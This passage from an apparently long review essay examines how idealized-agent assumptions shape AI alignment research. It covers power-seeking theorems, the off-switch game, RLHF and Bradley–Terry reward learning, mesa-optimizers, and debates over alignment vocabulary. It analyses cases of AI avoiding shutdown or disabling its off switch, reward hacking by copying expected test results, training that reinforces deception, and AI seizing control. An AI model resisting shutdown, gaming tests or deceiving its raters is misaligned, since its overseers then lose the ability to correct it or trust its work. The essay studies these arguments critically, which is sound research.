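where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the AI does $A$. This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.32 for one with ten equally likely outcomes.

For sequences of choices, Gallow finds two more biases, one toward keeping the same desires and one toward acts that leave more choices for later. In an online discussion of a draft, he explained that more plans begin with acts that leave more choices, but that these acts also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement. The bias toward keeping the same desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

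Gallow's way of drawing desires at random is less neutral than it looks. He scores each world independently, so how much the AI likes one world can't be predicted from how much it likes a nearly identical one. But someone who wants a quart of milk would be about equally happy in two worlds that differ only in the position of a leaf. An AI with desires like this might show more or less convergence than Gallow found, depending on what it wanted.

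### When power can't be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea of instrumental convergence, and he proves a more general result than Turner and colleagues. His agent can face any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but he calls this a substantive assumption and is skeptical of the coherence arguments for it. He also assumes that the utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that favors no outcome over another, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

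In Tarsney's framework, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it also lets the agent adjust each of the shared lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Staying alive typically fits this description, at least roughly, because a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. An agent may also accept some sacrifice or risk to reach a more powerful position, which is a stronger conclusion than that most rearrangements of a reward function favor that position.

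But most real choices involve tradeoffs. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Which position is better depends on what the agent is like:

| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
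|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is happy with almost any outcome wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney uses this case to prove that, without more information about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

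The prediction is stronger for an AI that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximizer would find that tempting unless it already expected a very good outcome or had to give up a great deal to try. If AI systems instead live among powerful rivals, as people do, the theorem may be of little use in predicting what they will do. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza.

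### Dropping optimality

Since real AI systems are not optimal, the original theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) tried to remove this limitation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure whose choices depend on adjustable settings, such as the reward function engineers use in training. The procedure is *retargetable* if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads to death has $n$ distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

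In their version of Pac-Man, the player can run into a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. The ghost has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in four. The theorem also covers a program that ignores the values, picks one of the three endings at random and brings it about. By the removal test, the conclusion doesn't depend on the program being a maximizer. It still depends on counting each rearrangement of the values equally and on the procedure being redirectable, so the theorem doesn't cover a program that always heads for the ghost.

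Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are easier to redirect by changing the rewards. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms will fetch a sword from one of them if swords earn more reward than keys, and will otherwise stay in the first room for the key.

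This is plausible, since people want training methods that work for many tasks. But designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues had already pointed out that designers try to pick rewards that produce good behavior, but added that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad power-seeking. Whether it is hard depends on how AI is developed and can't be inferred from the proportion of rearrangements.

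### Adding training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the theorem to trained agents. Their starting point is that different goals can fit the same training. For example, researchers trained an agent in the game CoinRun on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

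Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns one of the goals that fit its training and later faces an unfamiliar choice between shutting down and staying on. Training did not constrain the rewards in this new situation, so any rearrangement of them fits the training equally well. Suppose the agent's goal gives shutdown a one-time reward of 5, and gives rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to three states where it could stay forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in a state forever is worth ten times its reward, so the best of the three is worth 3 and the agent shuts down. But swapping the 5 with any of the smaller rewards makes staying on worth 50. Every goal that favors shutdown has three such counterparts, so at least three quarters of the goals favor staying on. With $n$ states where the agent could stay forever, the fraction is at least $n/(n+1)$.

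The setup favors this result. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, and no reward can be negative. If rewards could be negative, shutdown might be the best option, as it was for Wyeth and Hutter's agent when every reward was negative. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot return to any state it visited in training. An AI assistant that starts work at a new company will still deal with emails and calendars, and its training has probably influenced what it wants to do with them. Treating its goal as a random draw ignores this influence.

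Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, including the random draw, and ask for research that relaxes them. Their proof also assumes, without listing it, that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned, although Turner and Tadepalli had already shown how to do without optimality. The assumption may be harmless here, since a merely competent agent would probably notice the difference between 50 and 0.1. But this is how an idealization can persist in a field after someone has found a way to avoid it.

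| Result | What it assumes about the agent | Where the goals or settings come from |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Its policy is optimal | Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally |
| Turner and Tadepalli | New settings can redirect it to other outcomes | Every rearrangement of the settings counts equally |
| Krakovna and Kramar | It learns a goal and acts optimally for it | A random draw from the goals that fit its training |
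| Tarsney | It maximizes expected utility | A random draw that favors no outcome |

### How later papers described the theorem

Turner and colleagues cautioned that "learned policies are rarely optimal" and that their results didn't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But they expected the main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies, and suggested that designers might be unable to deactivate a misbehaving agent. They thus used the optimal policy as a stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", hoping that later work would connect it to real agents.

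Later papers kept most of the caveats. Krakovna and Kramar leave out the word "optimal" when they say the theorem shows that most reward functions give "reinforcement learning agents" an incentive to seek power. But in the next sentence they warn that a trained agent may not seek power, because it may not learn to optimize its reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists the claim that many goals create an incentive to seek power separately from the claim that training would reinforce such goals. Critics can also overstate what Turner and colleagues claimed. Thorstad's premise-shifting objection is a good reason not to base an argument for catastrophe on their paper, but they had not claimed to prove that AI would disempower humanity.

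Turner himself came to doubt that a trained system's reward function describes its goals. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli reports his argument that capable reinforcement learning algorithms don't necessarily produce systems that are best understood as optimizing reward. Turner and Tadepalli still predict that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce systems that seek power. They base this on speculation, labeled as such, that trained systems may pursue internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals. A result about most reward functions doesn't yield a forecast about most trained systems without some account of which goals each reward function produces.

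## The idealized human in methods that learn preferences

Engineers often estimate a reward function from what people do or say they prefer, rather than writing one by hand. To do this, they have to assume something about how people's choices relate to their values. The usual assumption is that the person is also an idealized agent, who maximizes utility except for random mistakes.

### A maximizer who makes random mistakes

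The standard model is *Boltzmann rationality*, which borrows a formula from physics. The probability that someone picks option $c$ is

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta U(c')}},$$

where $U(c)$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0 they toss a coin, and with $\beta$ at 5 they choose correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

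The model allows only random mistakes, which average out over many choices, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. It doesn't fit someone who always underestimates how long a job will take. The formula also gives odd answers when options are duplicates. If a diner picks fish over steak 73 percent of the time, the formula predicts that they will pick fish only 58 percent of the time when the menu lists the same steak twice.

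With two options, the formula depends only on the gap between their values. With $\beta$ set to 1, this is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model underlies *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to score responses so that the win rates predicted from its scores match people's choices as closely as possible. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

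Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C 73 percent of the time. A must then score one point above B, and B one point above C, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60 percent of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

A 73 percent win rate is also ambiguous, because it might come from one person who wavers or from 73 people who firmly want short answers and 27 who firmly want long ones. The model gives short answers the same one-point lead in both cases, and a system trained to maximize the score will give everyone short answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that reward learning can in this way act as a hidden rule for combining different people's preferences.

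Systematic mistakes cause a different problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If they do so regularly, the reward model cannot distinguish this habit from a real preference for confidence. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same risk for detailed and polite answers. If many of the better responses in the data are detailed, the model may reward detail even where it is irrelevant.

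*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that when developers choose pairs at random, any departure from the Bradley–Terry model sharply raises the number of comparisons they need. For $n$ items, the number grows roughly with $n^2$ instead of $n\log n$. With 1,000 items, and leaving other factors aside, that is a million comparisons instead of about 7,000. The paper also puts the departure at 8 percentage points, but this figure comes from an illustrative example that assumes a level of agreement among raters, so it is a poor guide to the error in real systems. The paper cautions that the theorem doesn't make current methods useless.

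### The off-switch game

The idealized human also appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known proposal for making AI systems accept shutdown. The paper describes a robot that wants to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

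Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$, and switching itself off is worth 0. A flawless human would allow the plan only if it was good, so deferring is worth $0.6\times10=6$. The robot therefore prefers to leave the off switch alone, because the person's decision reveals whether the plan is good.

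Now suppose the person errs with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10)+0.4e(-10)=6-10e,$$

and the robot defers only while $e$ is below 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the plan. As the robot becomes more confident, it demands a more reliable human:

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a flawless human | Highest error rate at which deferring is at least as good |
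|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The guarantee that the robot will always defer thus depends on a perfectly rational human. If the human can make mistakes, the robot is only guaranteed to defer to people whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also warn against making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, because that would make it less useful.

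When they allow for human error, they use a version of the Boltzmann model, which favors the result because it makes mistakes rare when the stakes are high. With $\beta = 1$, the person would misjudge the ±10 plan only about once in 22,000 times. But a plan can be both important and hard to understand, and a person might then judge it no better than chance.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown if it knows things the human doesn't, because the human may reject a plan they would have approved with the robot's information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had identified a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

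The proof also idealizes the robot. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the robot must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly for the proof to hold. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse to ask the human, since the answer could mislead it. In one of Neth's examples, a robot assistant thinks that the value of an expensive hotel to its owner is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5, so a 1.3 percent chance of mishearing the answer is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

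### Why behavior doesn't separate goals from mistakes

The natural response is to learn how people go wrong along with what they want, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't determine both. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. Someone who keeps losing at chess might want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or want nothing and move the pieces out of habit, and all three explanations fit every move.

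Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is short. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior. Collecting more data doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens the program, so "wants to win, plays badly" has an opposite that is about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person wants exactly what they did and is perfectly good at getting it. The same reasoning made Shah's twitching robot a utility maximizer.

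An explanation that people would find sensible has to be longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations have to be longer, but they don't prove it.

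"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that anyone who infers values from behavior needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake and can't be derived from observation. People presumably share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, so researchers who drop it have to replace it with a different model of human error, or they can't infer anything about values.

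Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A shopper who grabs the usual brand may be saving effort, so a system should learn more from choices the shopper thought about for longer. They think this assumption may narrow down the explanations of a person's behavior where simplicity fails to. It can't do so alone, because it would also fit a chess player who wants to lose and goes about it sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of the idea that treats biases as good solutions to the problems people's ancestors faced. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and wrongly equated human goals with what evolution selects for.

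### How far wrong the inferred values can go

Every model of human error will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. Two groups have studied this for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behavior, and reached rather different conclusions.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions can vary continuously, there is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the probabilities only at the actions that happen to be in the data, and they think such a case is unlikely in practice. They also show that the average error in the inferred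 values is at most proportional to the error in the human model if a further condition holds. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must never make that action more likely again. They found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

Their experiments were more encouraging. They collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players didn't allow enough for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect piloting might infer that they were aiming for the crash site. As Hong and colleagues made the assumed pilot more like the real ones, the estimate of the pad's position improved, and small errors in the model never produced enormous errors in the estimate. But the learner had to infer only one number, the position of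 the pad, which is much easier than inferring a person's values.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, since two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite order. Their own scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the environment, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

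A small mistake about a person's discount rate can make a learner rule out the person's true reward function. Suppose that function gives 900 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 one step later. If the person discounts by 0.9 per step, the later loss counts as 900, so the two cancel and the person has no reason to avoid the room. A learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.95 counts the loss as 950 and predicts that someone with this reward function would avoid the room. When the person walks through it, the learner rules out the true reward function. With larger rewards and penalties, an even smaller mistake would matter just as much.

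Few people have values like that. Skalse and Abate's result covers the worst case across all reward functions. They suggest that restricting which ones the learner considers might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't excluded. Hong and colleagues get their better result partly by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. I think the experiments are some evidence that typical errors are milder than the worst case, but they don't guarantee it, and people would want a guarantee for a powerful system.

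Getting $\beta$ wrong is harmless on Skalse and Abate's scale, because doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling all the values, which leaves their order unchanged. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error, whereas a model of a perfectly optimal person tolerates none, so adding noise to the ideal agent does help.

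Modeling a person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often, doesn't help enough if the person is biased in a consistent way. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did when the learner had the correct model of the person. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the learner wrongly infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

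### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

A perfect model of human error would still leave the objections that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticize a cluster of four claims, which they call *preferentist*:

- People act roughly so as to maximize a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build and analyze AI by that standard.
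- An AI aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences.
- An AI aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences.

Critics of preference learning mainly object that a preference records which option someone thinks is better, but not why. A rater who prefers one medical answer to another might value its accuracy or its kindness, and these could favor different answers next time. People work out their preferences from such reasons, sometimes on the spot, and sometimes their reasons don't determine which option is better. Preferences also change, so a system that aims to satisfy them might manipulate people into wanting something else. And satisfying preferences that have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings may not serve the person well.

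Combining preferences adds further problems. If most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will probably reproduce it. And if most users tell developers they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, that doesn't show whether they think the model should do it, all things considered.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. A good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what someone wants, leave hard choices to them, and refuse to help them hurt others. People would still have to agree on the standards, and a system could learn those badly too.

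Many researchers still treat preferences and values as the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on value alignment, found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Li (2026) likewise reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment strategies tend to assume a machine aligned with preferences is aligned with values.

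The obvious reply is that developers have used preference training to turn language models into helpful assistants without needing a correct theory of human choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly defends Bradley–Terry as "deliberately minimal", a local approximation rather than a claim that human values really are single numbers. In Hindriks's terms, this makes it a tractability assumption.

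Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They think a single score is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also suggest that RLHF works because raters mostly judge which response is more helpful or less harmful, rather than reporting what they personally want, so the system learns a rough version of those standards. On this reading, the Bradley–Terry model only has to describe how raters apply a standard, which is much easier than describing what they value.

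The reply therefore succeeds as a defense of RLHF as a training method, but it gives much less support to the claim that a reward model has captured people's values and will remain a good guide in new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect such models to generalize poorly beyond the context in which raters made their judgments. Most of the evidence that the method works comes from tasks where raters can tell a good response from a bad one. But a rater can see that a program runs and miss its security hole, and the reward model will then learn to score that program highly.

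## How words, tools and shared arguments keep an assumption in place

Developers who wanted to replace the Bradley–Terry model would also have to replace the reward models, training code and datasets of paired comparisons they have built around it. William Wimsatt calls this kind of dependence *generative entrenchment*. In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, he explains that the more things depend on an element of a system, the more likely changing it is to cause trouble elsewhere. The genetic code is the classic case. Almost every organism uses it to build proteins, so a mutation that changed the code would alter thousands of proteins at once and probably be fatal.

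Suppose changing an assumption has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking each thing that depends on it. If five things depend on the assumption, the change has a 59 percent chance of breaking none of them. If fifty do, the chance is about half a percent.

An entrenched element can still be a good one. Standard screw threads work well, and they are hard to change because so many machines use them. Entrenched elements can also sometimes be replaced. Wimsatt thinks changes to deeply entrenched elements usually fail but can be revolutionary when they work, and that a replacement has to preserve the main successes of what it replaces.

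Wimsatt gives expected-utility maximization as an example of an idealization that philosophers have mistaken for a foundation. He also describes one way this can happen. People often replace a hard problem with an easier one, and they may later mistake the answer to the easier problem for an answer to the original. Early geneticists worked out how parents pass traits to offspring by setting aside how genes produce those traits, and for a while some people took this for a complete account of heredity. In alignment research, "What would a system that maximizes this utility function do?" is usually easier to answer than "What will the system that comes out of this training do?"

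### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott criticized his fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Naming code after its purpose is harmless if the programmer knows how to achieve that purpose. But nobody knew how to make a program understand anything, so programmers who named code UNDERSTAND were assuming it would succeed. McDermott suggested calling the main loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 understood. A researcher could also name the loop after what it did, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Paine (2009), in a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, reports that McDermott called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics" and admitted to making the same mistakes.

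Alex Turner, the lead author of the first power-seeking theorem, applied McDermott's complaint to alignment research in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). He lists about twenty suspect terms, several of which come from models of ideal agents:

| Term | What it refers to in a trained network | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network | Something the network wants |
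| Discount rate | How much less the algorithm counts later rewards | The network's own impatience |
| Optimal policy | A policy that further training no longer changes | The best possible choice in every situation |
| Agent | A network that came out of reinforcement learning | Something with a will |

Turner's list includes "power-seeking", a term from his own theorem. He estimates that he wasted about 3,000 hours because of misleading words.

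### What reward does during training

Sutton and Barto introduce reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal. Readers can easily take this as a description of what the trained system wants, a reading that Turner argued in 2022 is usually wrong. He said he had believed it himself even after writing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press makes the algorithm strengthen whatever computations led up to it, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but it would have no obvious reason to. Thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier successes, so training never strengthened them. The robot may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would gradually make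 the robot care about buttons and stop picking up trash.

Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. A real robot that did this would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't show that the robot must end up pressing the button.

Turner's argument was about algorithms that adjust a policy directly. He allowed that a trained system *could* come to want reward above all else, and denied only that this follows from the nature of reinforcement learning. AIXI does maximize reward by definition, but he considers it a poor guide to trained systems.

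He later withdrew one of his supporting arguments. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so it would develop other goals first. But developers now train language models on text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text discusses reward. A thought like "this will get a high reward" might therefore be present from the start, and training could strengthen it.

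The word "reward" then caused a second misunderstanding. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had defined "reward hacking" to include both tampering with the mechanism that calculates reward and getting a high score by doing the task in an unintended way, such as copying the expected test results into a program instead of making the program work. When language models began doing the latter, people asked Turner whether this refuted his argument, which was about systems that want the reward signal itself. He drafted a partial retraction before remembering that this behavior didn't refute his argument.

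It can also be hard to tell which claim someone is making. Turner criticized a slide by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for implying that trained agents will maximize reward, but someone else thought Bengio meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward.

### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

A trained system might still pursue a goal, even if the goal isn't reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for one way this could happen. In the paper, an optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that score well. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs its own search, possibly for a different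 objective. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things will do equally well in training, but not in mazes where the doors are blue.

Hubinger and colleagues chose their words carefully. They wanted to replace the older term "optimization daemon", which came from discussions of humans and evolution and which they thought made networks sound too much like people. Their definition also excludes systems that only look like maximizers from outside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Saying that it maximizes the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap is as uninformative as the utility function of Shah's twitching robot.

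They also wrote that a trained network need not be an optimizer, and that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers were "very poorly understood". In a footnote, they said that they assumed a system that searches will have a coherent objective, and that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

Despite the caveats, the term influenced which questions people asked. Hubinger and colleagues defined *inner alignment* as making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the training objective, and *outer alignment* as making the training objective match what the programmers want. Anyone who works on inner alignment in this sense assumes that the network has an internal objective. A network with only a large collection of habits could also behave badly in unfamiliar situations, but the definition would not cover its failures.

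*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarizes Turner's objection to a strategy based on this division. The strategy is to write a training objective that very accurately expresses what people want, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner argues that each step involves either an unnecessary assumption or a serious difficulty that researchers could avoid.

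A term can be hard to give up even for people who no longer accept the idea behind it. One participant in the discussion of Turner's 2024 essay no longer endorsed "mesa-optimizer" as a way of thinking about the problem, but still used it as a username.

### Would the arguments survive without the words?

In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner also makes the much stronger claim that a lot of the case for accidents with advanced AI comes down to "subtle word games". Several people who agreed with him about the vocabulary rejected this claim. One of them pointed to researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known argument about how ordinary training could produce an AI that seizes control. Turner thought the argument depended heavily on the word "reward", and that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals the AI might have. The critic disagreed, saying the argument would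 still hold if "reward" were replaced with a phrase like "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

One version of the removal test replaces a word with a neutral description. In one argument, training makes a system maximize reward, so the system will seize control of its reward button. In neutral terms, the premise is that training strengthens computations that came before button presses, and the conclusion no longer follows. In another argument, people sometimes give high scores to answers that deceive them, so training may strengthen a tendency to deceive. This argument works just as well without the word "reward".

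One critic proposed objecting to a term only when someone reasons badly with it. He was confident that by "expectation" he meant a weighted average and not a conscious anticipation, and he didn't want to prove it every time. Turner replied that this was roughly what he already did. He had come to distrust the words after conversations in which people who used them made mistakes that matched the words' misleading associations. His experience is some evidence that the vocabulary does harm, but other people can't check those conversations, and he may more easily notice mistakes that fit his theory. Another critic argued that even if most people make such mistakes, a field's success depends much more on its best work than on its average.

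Precise substitutes can also make an argument harder to follow. Turner's replacement for "utility" is 33 words long, and critics pointed out that long phrases take up people's attention. One critic preferred to ask for an example. If someone claims that an unbounded optimizer would take over the world, a listener can ask for a specific case and might hear about an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. The listener can then ask whether anything like current AI would *want* shoes in the relevant sense.

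Descriptions of AI may even affect the systems they describe, because language models learn from text about AI. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model could learn the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward and then act it out. If he is right, an inaccurate description of AI could become more accurate because people kept repeating it.

### The model with the theorems

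Expected-utility maximizers are much easier to prove things about than most other agents. Apart from ties, a maximizer's probabilities and utility function determine what it will do in any situation. An agent with gaps in its preferences is harder to work with. The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that allows such gaps by dropping the completeness axiom, but the utility function is then no longer unique, and the theory doesn't determine what the agent will choose where it has no preference.

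In one forum discussion, someone asked why some researchers at MIRI still treated expected-utility maximizers as the main example of a dangerous AI. One participant answered that researchers have no good formal models of goal-directed systems that fall short of maximizing utility, so they don't know how to reason about such systems. He or she thought this was the main cause of the field's overemphasis on maximizers. Another warned that studying a broader class of agents could make the problem harder, because fewer things would be true of all of them.

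In his work on power, for example, Tarsney adopts expected-utility maximization as the field's standard assumption, even though he doubts the coherence arguments that usually support it. He says so openly, so there is nothing wrong with this, and in Hindriks's terms it is a tractability assumption. But it makes the number of theorems about utility maximizers very weak evidence that future AI systems will be utility maximizers. Those theorems are easier to prove, so researchers would prove more of them whether or not future systems maximize utility.

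Formal work can also come to depend on utility theory without anyone keeping track. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, thinks this has happened in alignment research. His argument involves a strange bet. Someone who is very good at predicting an agent's behavior tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask the agent for 50 dollars. If it lands heads, they give the agent 1 million dollars, but only if they predict that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

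$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 50 = 499{,}975 \text{ dollars.}$$

Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that considers only its current world will keep its 50 dollars. An agent that could modify itself before the toss would therefore turn itself into one that pays. Garrabrant calls such an agent *updateless*. After it makes an observation, it still cares about the possible worlds in which that observation would have been different.

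Garrabrant says that every argument he knows for having a utility function assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds that its observations have ruled out. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, for example, someone who wins the coin toss is supposed to choose as if losing had never been possible. An updateless agent needn't choose that way, so the argument doesn't show that it must satisfy the independence axiom. Garrabrant concludes that rational agents can have utility functions but don't have to.

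The same community had developed updateless decision theory, and usually stated it in terms of choosing the policy with the highest expected utility. Garrabrant thinks its members failed to notice that they should have reconsidered utility at that point. He says utility theory was so simple that people assumed it "all over the place, without tracking the dependency". This is close to Wimsatt's description of entrenchment, and it comes from someone who helped build the theory. But other participants disputed parts of his argument. One thought updateless reasoning was incomplete without some principle of coherence, and so couldn't refute expected utility.

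The phrase "expected-utility maximizer" has also become a convenient shorthand. Wei Dai said in the same discussion that he sometimes used it to mean whatever theory of rationality philosophers eventually accept, although he couldn't find an example when he searched his old posts. Garrabrant objected that the phrase carries a specific commitment. An expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes, because an average can't be higher than all the numbers being averaged. But a parent with one treat and two children might prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child.

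### Arguments that people pass on in conversation

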